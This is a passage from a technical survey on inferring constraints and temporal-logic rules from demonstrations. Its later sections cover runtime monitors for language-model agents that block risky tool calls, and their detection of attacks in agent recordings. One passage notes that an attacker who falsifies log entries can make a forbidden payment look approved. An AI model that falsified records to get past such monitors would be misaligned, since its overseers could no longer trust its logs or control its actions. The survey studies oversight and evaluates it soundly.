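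Their proof starts from the fact that a successful expert never enters the tube, since every path from there ends in failure. Forbidding the whole tube therefore removes none of the expert's options, and the best behaviour stays the same. Now compare the expert with someone who has the same reward but no constraint. Let ρ_E(s) be how often the expert visits state s, and ρ₀(s) how often the unconstrained person does. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

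ln(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s))

The score is infinite inside the tube because ρ_E(s) is zero there. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, the score is finite outside the tube, so the states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube.

An entropy bonus guarantees this condition in the theory, but real drivers leave many safe places unvisited, and a learner would mark those as forbidden too. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce the problem, as they did for the false walls in the ant's maze.

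Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a more sluggish version by up to 0.7. Simulated experts, which knew where the obstacle was, gave about 200 demonstrations for each version, with varied starts and goals. Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm learned a constraint from each set. For comparison, a numerical solver computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 positions and headings.

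The sluggish car had the larger tube and the larger learned constraint. The learned regions resembled the calculated tubes, though the comparison was mainly visual. The accuracy scores, averaged over three repetitions, measure how closely the learned regions match the obstacle rather than the tube. For the agile car, the tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why the effect went unnoticed, since researchers usually test constraint inference on agile robots.

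With different brakes, the result depends on how the new car uses the constraint. If an engineer programs the car to brake when it reaches the learned 10-metre margin, the weaker brakes let it hit the wall at √(100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10) ≈ 7 m/s. If the car instead plans with its own dynamics and treats the learned region as forbidden, it starts braking at 20 metres, because braking later would take it into that region.

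Transfer in the opposite direction makes the constraint too strict. A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes makes a car with strong brakes slow down 20 metres from the wall, although 10 metres would be enough. If this second car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it already violates the constraint, so no plan can satisfy it.

Qadri and colleagues reach similar conclusions by argument, without a transfer experiment. They expect no harm when a constraint passes from a very agile robot to a less agile one that plans with its own dynamics, and too much caution in the other direction. They also predict too much caution when a constraint passes from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, but this doesn't follow from their premises. A policy that keeps the sluggish robot safe never enters that robot's tube, which by their ordering contains the moderately agile robot's tube.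 So the constraint learned from the moderately agile robot excludes no policy that is safe for the sluggish one.

One proposal is to collect demonstrations under several dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this leaves the tube of the car with the stronger brakes, and that tube is still larger than the wall. The overlap approaches the true failures only if some demonstrator is very agile, or if different demonstrators can escape from different sides.

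Methods based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions depend on the demonstrator in another way. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods recover a constraint by assuming that each demonstration was locally optimal under the dynamics and control method that produced it.

Learning the tube is also useful because a planner can use it to immediately discard states from which failure is unavoidable, and calculating a tube normally requires knowing the failure set in advance. Formulas can also depend on the demonstrator's brakes, just as a learned region does, if they are built from a predicate such as "closer than 10 metres".

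### A penalty or a separate constraint

Engineers who know the demonstrator's reward can represent a prohibition in two ways. Reward correction adds a learned number to the known reward of each state and action to make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Constraint inference learns a separate cost and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget, which is zero for a hard constraint.

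*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that reward correction learns faster but transfers less safely. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed is lower for reward correction by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Upper bounds don't prove that constraint inference needs that many more samples, but reward correction did learn faster in the experiments.

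A reward correction that explains an expert's detour may not keep a robot out of a forbidden cell when the goal's reward increases. In a 2 × 5 grid, the short route to a goal worth 10 passes through a forbidden cell, and the expert takes a detour. With γ = 0.7, a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell explains this choice, because at the fork the short route is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.4. If the goal is later worth 20, the short route is worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and the detour only 4.8, so the robot goes through the forbidden cell. Yue and colleagues also add random movements to the new environment, which lowers the detour's value to about 4.0, but the larger reward alone is enough to cause the violation.

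A hard constraint on the cell keeps the robot out, however large the reward for entering. Yue and colleagues prove this for every state and action that is forbidden in both the old and new environments and would bring extra reward in both. The proof doesn't cover a prohibition that exists only in the new environment, or one that nobody had a reason to break in the old one.

The experiment compared the two approaches on four grids of 7 × 7 cells, with simulated experts and three repetitions. In the original environments, the agent moved at random on 5% of steps and the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, random moves rose to 10% and the goals were worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The learners could ask for the expert's action in any state and try any move as often as they liked, which is far more access than a set of recordings gives. Reward correction produced unsafe behaviour in the new environments.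 With the inferred constraints, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

The methods ranked in the same order in a test with a simulated two-legged cheetah, which had to stay out of the area behind a certain line. In the new environment, Yue and colleagues increased all rewards by 10% and added noise to the sensor readings. Reward correction learned faster in the original environment but failed to prevent violations in the new one, where the inferred constraint did better. Because the rewards and sensor noise changed together, this test doesn't show which change caused the violations.

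In another experiment, they separated the causes by raising only the value of the goal. They kept the dynamics of one grid fixed and allowed a small budget for violations.

| Value of the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Inferred constraint | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A learned constraint with a budget can still fail when the dynamics change. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the true cost of visiting a cell is 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the visit is forbidden. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which explains the expert's behaviour equally well because it also exceeds the budget. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, still over the budget, but the learned expected cost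 is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is under it, so the robot tries to enter the cell.

### Rescaling the penalty

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer constraints with a simpler method. Constraint inference usually alternates between three problems: finding a cost, finding a multiplier that sets how heavily the cost weighs against the reward, and finding the best policy for both. But if the learner may multiply its cost by any positive number, it can build the multiplier into the cost, which leaves only two problems to solve.

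The experiments used five simulated robot tasks, most of which limited how far the robot could go in one direction, with expert runs from an existing benchmark. Each test was repeated five times and compared the new method with two earlier methods, a standard constraint inference method and a simpler imitation method. The full version of the new method earned more reward before the first violation than the constraint inference method on all four summary statistics, and had fewer runs with a violation on three of the four.

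Plain IRL's lead is less certain than it appears, because results varied widely between repetitions and the methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped in two of the five tasks. Hugessen and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm than the earlier methods did, which may explain some of the difference. They conclude that plain IRL can compete with constraint inference, but not that it is always better.

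The two papers agree about learning in the original environment but differ about transfer, and much of the difference comes from how they use the learned numbers. Yue and colleagues add the old correction, unchanged, to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues say the learned function should be used as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. In the grid with the larger prize, doubling the correction to −6 lowers the short route's value to 3.8, below the detour's 4.8, so the robot takes the safe detour again. An algorithm can find such a multiplier by raising it until the learned cost stays within the budget.

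Multiplying the learned function turns it into a ban only if it is close to zero wherever behaviour is allowed. Hugessen and colleagues encourage this by penalising any cost the function assigns to the expert's own steps. A general reward correction has no such restriction, so it may account for the detour partly through a bonus for the safe route, and multiplying that bonus doesn't ban the unsafe route.

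Hugessen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues disagree over whether a learned penalty transfers as well as a constraint, but neither group ran the experiment that would settle it. Hugessen and colleagues didn't test their function in a changed environment, and Yue and colleagues didn't rescale theirs. Yue and colleagues do show that copying a penalty into a new reward without rescaling it is unsafe. The lava route that opened up when a charging tile was removed is the same failure, caused by a changed layout instead of a larger prize.

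### Rewards built for transfer

A fair test of reward learning should use methods designed for new conditions. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* learns one reward for the whole behaviour, then splits it into a task reward and a constraint. The task reward uses only features that a person chose as relevant to the goal, such as the distance to it. The algorithm makes the task reward explain as much of the behaviour as possible and treats the rest as the constraint. In a new environment, the user supplies a new task reward, and training sets a new multiplier for the old constraint.

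In the main test, a simulated tray task, the robot had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. It learned from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then tested it with three types of object in 6,000 environments, half of which had random starts and goals. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases and outperformed the next best of five other methods by up to 72%. The success rates of three of the other methods fell drastically when the objects were new.

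The method had the lowest violation rate in two more simulated tasks, following a wall at a fixed distance and wiping a curved surface with steady pressure, each tested on 100 new shapes. A real robot arm also learned to carry the bar, using 16 demonstrations from a trained controller, and then carried a T-shaped object.

This is strong evidence that reward learning can produce a reusable constraint. But the method depends on the choice of task features. If these had included the object's tilt, the algorithm could have put the tilt limit in the task part and lost it when the task changed. The three constraints also concern only the current moment, so the tests don't show how the method would handle rules like the drying rule.

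Villin and colleagues choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. Among the methods they compared, theirs learned the reward that worked best under dynamics absent from the demonstrations. The method suits a laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of objects but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. If the learner misestimates how error-prone the expert is, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

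When a learner has only one environment and does not know the relevant features, the theorem on reward transfer implies that many rewards will fit the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in other environments. Picking any one of these rewards is risky, and preparing for the worst one can make the robot far too cautious. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead averages over all of them, giving equal weight to every behaviour that the expert might have shown.

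For an expert who always acts optimally, the average reward in each visited state is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action, up to rescaling. For an expert who makes mistakes as described by the maximum causal entropy model, the average reward is ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

But the average reward favours repeating the expert's actions, regardless of what they now lead to. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this on 10 × 10 grids, using a simulated expert whose policy they knew exactly and a new environment that reverses the direction of every move. The resulting robot mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions, much as a second method designed only for imitation did. In the building with the locked corridor, the average reward would give the robot 1 for each push against the door, so it would never cross the rug. Averaging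 is a reasonable way to treat all the candidate rewards equally, but it can't supply the missing information about what the expert wanted.

### Few direct comparisons

Very few studies compare inferred formulas with strong reward learners under changed conditions. Apart from the hand-built example of the removed tile, the main one is by Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*. Their method learns a temporal formula as a constraint while taking the task reward as known, and it alternates between two steps:

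1. A genetic algorithm combines and alters formulas. A formula scores higher the more of the robot's earlier runs it rejects, but scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. Longer formulas lose points.
2. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current formula. An automaton supplies the necessary memory, and the algorithm spreads the penalty for a violation over the steps of the run, so that the robot doesn't have to wait until the end to learn from it.

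The user supplies no template. The algorithm starts from short formulas about single measurements, such as "this measurement stays below one threshold until that measurement exceeds another threshold". It also fits the thresholds.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with temporal constraints, comparing it with methods including transferable reward decomposition and hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning. The learned formulas had the lowest violation scores, earned rewards close to the expert's, and transferred better to new environments. In a real-robot task that required inserting a peg while keeping it in contact with the hole, a learned formula also transferred to a tilted hole.

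Testing under changed conditions favours formulas when the true rule is temporal, as one would expect. A constraint that depends only on the current state can't express most such rules, so comparing it with a formula doesn't separate whether a method can represent the rule from whether what it has learned still holds when conditions change. Including a reward machine learned from the same demonstrations would separate the two, because it also has memory. Including rules that don't require memory would also make the comparison fairer to rewards. Until someone runs such tests, there is no good estimate of how much of the advantage comes from the formulas themselves.

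### When the detectors fail

A formula refers to predicates, and while the robot is running, a detector has to decide at every step which of them are true. If the detector is wrong, the robot can violate the formula even when the formula is correct.

If the pool's lighting hides a blue tile from the detector, the robot does not register that it is wet and recharges anyway, which violates the drying rule. If the lighting hides a brown tile, the robot does not register that it has dried off, so it does not recharge.

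The automaton's state depends on earlier readings, so a misread colour can have lasting effects. After one false reading of blue, the automaton stays in its "wet" state until the robot next reads brown, and a false reading of yellow during that time moves it to "broken" permanently. A reward machine for the same rule has the same problem. A reward that depends only on the current colour is right again at the next correct reading, but it can't express the drying rule.

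*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tests agents that follow reward machines with faulty detectors. In one simulated task, an agent digs for gold on a grid, using a model that estimates whether each square contains any. With a perfect model, all the methods did nearly as well as possible. One method treated a square as containing gold if the estimated probability passed a threshold. This worked while errors were small but failed whenever an error moved an estimate across the threshold.

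Another method tracked the probability that the agent had already found gold, and updated it as if each dig were an independent chance. The agent usually exploited this by digging in the same square repeatedly. If the model gives an empty square a 30% chance of gold, five digs raise the estimated chance of success to 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. A method that accounted for dependencies between predicates at different times was much more robust.

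If the detector misses the brown tile 20% of the time and the errors are independent, stepping on the tile twice leaves a 4% chance of missing it both times. But if a lamp causes the error, the detector may miss the tile every time.

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies detectors separately from learning by giving agents correct, hand-made reward machines and corrupting only the detector readings. At each step, the program alters one randomly chosen reading with a probability set by the experimenter. Any loss of performance can therefore be traced to the corrupted readings, though real detectors rarely fail so evenly.

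*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also covers learning. It treats each reading as uncertain and draws several definite traces from each noisy trace. It also defines rewards over beliefs about the current memory state, so the agent doesn't have to commit to a single guess about that state.

### A test procedure

A test has to count violations, such as touching lava, separately from needless refusals, because a robot can avoid all violations by never moving, or all needless refusals by ignoring every rule. A needless refusal means that the robot gives up, or takes a clearly worse route, although the true rule allowed a better one.

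Suppose 100 trials offer a shortcut across lava and another 100 offer a shortcut across harmless orange tiles. A robot that avoids every shortcut never crosses lava but needlessly refuses all 100 orange shortcuts, so it is right in 50% of trials. A robot that takes every orange shortcut but also crosses lava in ten trials is right in 95%, so it scores higher even though it is the only one that violates the constraint.

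The following procedure applies to formulas, constraints and rewards alike:

1. Write down the true rule, and choose an independent way to measure whether the robot has broken it. If the robot's own detector also keeps the score, a tile it misses will never count as a violation.
2. Fix the learned result and measure both error counts in the original conditions.
3. Change one factor and leave the others alone: the layout, the dynamics, the body, the task, the detectors or the norm. Increase the change in small steps, as Yue and colleagues did with the value of the goal, to find where the result stops working.
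4. For each change, include situations in which breaking the rule would pay and situations in which an unusual action is allowed. Otherwise a missing ban or a false one may never show.
5. Run each test once with the robot's own detectors and once with correct readings. If the errors disappear with correct readings, the detectors are at fault and not the rule.
6. Compare the robot with a planner that knows the true rule and has the same body and dynamics. If this planner can't finish the task either, a refusal isn't needless.
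7. Change several factors together, because two harmless changes may be harmful in combination.

When the norm itself changes, the old result should fail, and it is useful to measure how much work it takes to correct. Correcting a formula might only require editing one clause, while correcting a reward might require a new set of demonstrations.

A comparison is fair only if every method gets equal help. If the formula learner receives the predicates and an automaton, the reward learner should receive the same predicates and memory, and it should be able to rescale its penalties. Either all the methods should plan with the new dynamics or none should.

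The tests also differ in what they count. The tests of transferable reward decomposition measured the share of steps with a violation, while Hugessen and colleagues measured the share of runs with one. If 1% of steps in 100-step runs are violations, the share of runs with a violation could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. For a prohibition, the share of runs usually matters more, because a single violation can't be undone. But measuring it takes many runs. Even 300 runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

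## Applying learned rules to robots and language-model agents

A learned formula classifies finished runs as acceptable or unacceptable, but a robot has to choose its next move while the run is still in progress. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, track the automaton's state as the robot moves, and plan only through situations from which the robot can still satisfy the formula.

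### Planning with the automaton's memory

Suppose the robot is on a map with five tiles and tracks the drying rule with the automaton's three memory states (dry, wet and broken). It starts on a plain tile, and the only way forward is across a blue tile to a junction. From the junction, it can move to a yellow charger or a brown tile. The robot has to recharge without breaking the drying rule.

The planner pairs each tile with each memory state, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, and works backwards from the goal. The pair "charger, dry" gets the number 0. Any pair that can reach it in one move gets 1, and so on.

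| Tile | Moves to the goal if dry | Moves to the goal if wet |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0 | impossible, because arriving wet breaks the rule |
| Junction | 1 | 3 |
| Brown | 2 | never wet here |
| Blue | never dry here | 4 |
| Start | 5 | 5 |

The robot always moves to a pair with a lower number. It is wet when it first reaches the junction, so it goes to the brown tile, returns dry, and then recharges. Pairs with the memory state "broken" never get a number.

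Without the brown tile, only "charger, dry" and "junction, dry" keep their numbers, so the planner detects before the first move that the task is impossible. A monitor that only blocks rule-breaking steps would let the robot enter the water and then keep it off the charger forever.

If a person or another machine is also moving around, the planner can treat the task as a game. A pair gets a number on the robot's turn if at least one move leads to a numbered pair, but on the other player's turn only if every possible move does. The resulting guarantee covers only the moves that the engineer included in the model.

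### When no plan satisfies the rule

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which concerns vehicles in traffic, gives three reasons why no route may satisfy every rule: other road users break the rules, the rules are too strict, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. Learned rules are especially likely to be too strict if the learner saw only good runs. A robot that maximises a learned reward gets no warning of such problems, because some route always scores highest, even if it involves recharging while wet.

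Researchers have proposed several ways to continue:

- Rank the rules. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a route that satisfies the most important parts. The 2026 planner first tries to satisfy everything, and only if that fails does it minimise violations in order of priority.
- Separate hard rules from soft ones. In *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020), breaking a hard rule has an infinite cost, while breaking a soft one has a finite cost that depends on how far the robot departs from it.
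- List the permitted exceptions. In *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021), the user states which tasks the robot may skip or replace, and at what cost.

All three need a person to decide, for example, whether recharging while wet is worse than letting the battery run out. That decision is harder when the rule was learned, because the demonstrations may not show the rule's purpose. If stopping is harmless, the robot should stop and ask before it relaxes a learned prohibition.

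### Learning an automaton for a changing environment

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn an automaton directly from demonstrations and then plan with it. Reactive synthesis means computing a strategy that completes the task whatever the environment does, within the limits of the model. The learning has three steps:

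1. Combine the demonstrations into a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch, and count how many runs pass through each point.
2. Merge points that have similar continuations. A setting controls how readily the algorithm merges them.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities, which the planner treats as the demonstrator's preferences.

In the first test, a simulated underwater robot had to avoid coral and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, preferably the shipwreck first. The learner received 1,000 traces that a program had drawn from a known automaton. It recovered the automaton's structure exactly and its probabilities to within 0.02. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path, the robot visited the fish first and still completed the task.

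They also used the five demonstrations from the coloured grid. Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier formula search. But the automaton also required the robot to recharge one step after leaving a brown tile, because the robot had done so in every demonstration that included a brown tile. The earlier search couldn't have produced this mistaken rule because its formulas had no "next" operator.

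With a setting that merged points more readily, the automaton lost both the lava rule and the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a charger. To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues have an engineer supply a safety formula. The algorithm may then merge two points only if they have the same memory state in the safety formula's automaton. The researchers prove that the learned automaton accepts no unsafe run if every demonstration is safe. In this test, however, the safety formula already contained the lava rule and a version of the drying rule, so the prohibitions came from the engineer, not the demonstrations.

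To plan, the researchers treat moving objects as opponents and calculate the possible trade-offs between energy use and the demonstrated preferences. In one simulated game, the robot had to catch moving fish. One strategy guaranteed energy use of at most 40, while another allowed up to 59 but followed the preferences more closely. In 1,000 simulations with random opponents, the robot completed the task every time and stayed within the guaranteed limits. Calculating the trade-offs took between 3.5 and 27 minutes in four benchmark tasks.

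A real robot arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations. Five used the fastest method, three took 1.4 times as many actions and one took three times as many. The arm used the fastest method because it was also the most common one. Watanabe and colleagues didn't compare their approach with a learned reward.

### Following temporal instructions with learned behaviours

A robot also needs the skills to carry out a formula. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns these skills from demonstrations, and a person supplies the formula when the robot is already in use. The paper therefore tests how well a robot follows a given formula, but it doesn't test learned formulas.

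One neural network proposes short sequences of actions, and another predicts which predicates will be true the next time any of them changes. The controller then gives each automaton state the value γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions to acceptance and γ is between 0 and 1. States that cannot reach acceptance get 0.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a wet robot has to dry off and recharge. Being dry but not yet recharged is worth 0.9, because one more transition completes the task. Reaching the charger first is worth 0. A movement with a 90% chance of leading to the charger first and a 10% chance of leading to a brown tile first scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A movement with an 80% chance of leading to the brown tile first scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the robot chooses that one.

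In a simulated navigation test, the robot learned from 10,000 scripted demonstrations, each leading to a single coloured region. It then followed each of three complex instructions in all 50 attempts. DOPPLER, the best of the three other methods tested on these instructions, succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of attempts.

The second test used six hours of recordings of people controlling a simulated robot arm without a set task. The arm was given six composite instructions involving objects such as a drawer and a switch, and satisfied them in 94.3% of attempts on average. For three extra safety constraints, such as keeping out of a region, the controller also adjusted the chosen movements to increase the margin, which raised the average success rate from 14% to 92.7%. In all five trials, a real arm trained on 130 demonstrations of pouring from a box repeated a two-bowl pouring cycle three times.

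Zoellner and colleagues do not guarantee that the robot will satisfy the formula, because the controller looks only one change ahead. It also measures distance in the automaton rather than on the map, so it could send a robot into the water where there is no brown tile. Finally, it treats predictions about different predicates as independent. If a tile has a predicted 80% chance of being brown and a 20% chance of being yellow, the controller assigns a 16% chance to the tile being both.

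### Hand-written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching files, sending emails or running code. Each action is a tool call, and the sequence of calls forms a trace. "Get approval before deleting a file" is a temporal rule about this trace, like the drying rule.

People still write most temporal rules for these agents by hand. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for such rules, such as G(search → F cite), which requires the agent to cite a source at some point after every search. Before each tool call, the program adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the extended trace definitely breaks a rule. It checks obligations such as the citation rule only at the end of the run.

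They tested seven models on artificial tasks, with 360 runs per model for each way of enforcing the rules. A program produced a correct trace for each task and derived the rules from it. The score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed. One way of enforcing the rules blocked a bad call and warned the agent, but let the agent insist. This improved the score for five models. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.789 to 0.961, but Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.874 to 0.829. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations, and three models did worse with it than with no enforcement.

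Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as part of the reward for training a small model. The model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775. They note that in real use experts would have to write the rules, and that blocking a call halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm.

Language models can help write rules for agents. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a model to extract rules, including rules about order, from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. However, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when models translate ordinary language into temporal logic, the formulas are usually well formed but often express the wrong property.

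### Learning and revising rules from agent runs

Systems that learn rules for language-model agents mostly use recordings of the agents themselves, not human demonstrations. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns automata from both successful and failed runs, and uses them to flag runs of a coding agent that are likely to fail. An automaton learned this way describes how agents behave, which may differ from how they should behave.

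*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) uses two to ten traces to find the steps that every successful run includes. With so few traces, an unnecessary step can look required. If half of all successful runs include such a step, two random runs will both include it 25% of the time.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start from rules that experts have already written, and revise them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their program repeats these steps:

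1. Find the safe runs that the rules wrongly flag and the unsafe runs that they miss.
2. Use a logic solver to find a few predicates that separate the two groups.
3. Use these predicates to propose changes, such as adding an exception or a new rule.
4. Keep the change that improves the score most, and stop if none does.

For example, a rule against deleting files might gain an exception for temporary ones.

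Ma and colleagues used 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. Revising the rules raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs caught, from 0.698 to 0.980 for code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for the robots. Ma and colleagues say these results come from runs held out from learning, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data. A separate test with 30% of the runs held out is a better guide to performance on new tasks, and it gave 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robots. The advantage of the revised rules is uncertain for the robots because a language model that classified runs after seeing ten labelled examples scored 0.881 on them in the main test, compared with 0.813 for code.

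Ten practitioners rated the rules and the language model's explanations from 1 to 5. The rules averaged 4.97 for being understandable and 4.83 for being easy to modify, while the explanations averaged 3.45 and 2.73. These ratings measure opinion, and nobody tested whether the participants could predict what a rule would block. The rules are also simpler than temporal formulas because each one checks a single event. Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work.

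In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested whether a language model can write rules without any correction. Each rule names a tool, describes in words what counts as an incident, and gives instructions for repairing the damage. They gave the model three rules written by developers and some examples of risky tasks. The table shows the share of incidents that each set of rules detected.

| Agent | Rules written by developers | Rules written by the model |
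|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 95.6% of 567 incidents | 84.6% of 557 |
| Simulated household robot | 100% of 143 | 96.0% of 149 |
| Uses a web browser | 93.6% of 47 | 88.6% of 44 |

Some of the model's rules were too specific. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave would not cover a metal spoon. Others were too abstract, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which could raise an alarm when someone heats a potato. Some required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a person needs to check and correct such rules. They measured false alarms only for the developers' rules, which raised none on 85 safe tasks.

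### What the logs record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what traces record as on what the rule language can express. For example, a rule about approval is useless if the log doesn't record approvals. The paper applied five general rules to existing recordings of agents, some of which had been under attack. Each rule required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money.

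In one large collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 normal runs. None of the collection's 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval, so the rules flagged every risky action, just as a list of keywords would have. Better logging wouldn't have helped, because the user sent only one message at the start of each run and could not approve anything later. In another collection, where agents had to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything.

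More informative traces let Kekatos and colleagues replace the approval rule for bank transfers with a more precise one, which flags payments to recipients missing from earlier account records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of 25 normal runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule also depends on trustworthy records, because an attacker who can add a false entry can make a forbidden payment look acceptable.

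The same gaps limit learning, since a learner can't find the rule "get approval before deleting" if no recording contains an approval.

### Checks before adopting a learned rule

A person who is considering a learned rule should check six things:

1. **The records.** Every predicate in the rule should appear in the logs, and neither the agent nor an outsider should be able to falsify it.
2. **The reason for each clause.** The demonstrator can say whether the robot really has to recharge one step after leaving the brown tile, or just happened to.
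3. **Example runs.** Reading the formula isn't enough, as the participants in Siu and colleagues' study showed. The reviewer should also judge runs that the rule barely accepts or barely rejects. In a drinks task, for example, Watanabe and colleagues wrote "never pour the third bottle before the first two" as G(third → X(¬first ∧ ¬second)). This works if the trace lists only pours. If it also contains empty steps, the formula accepts {third}, { }, {first}.
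4. **A plan.** A planner should be able to complete the task under the rule in the place where the robot will work. Doing nothing shouldn't count as success, as it did for the learned rule that a system could satisfy by never cooling a room.
5. **False alarms.** The rule should first run without the power to block anything, on ordinary tasks and under changed conditions. At the 29.3% rate above, an agent with 100 ordinary tasks a day would face about 29 interruptions.
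6. **The response to a violation.** Someone has to decide whether the system should warn, block, undo the action or call a person, and who may change the rule. The right response to a forbidden payment may be to block it, but a robot carrying a patient shouldn't simply stop.
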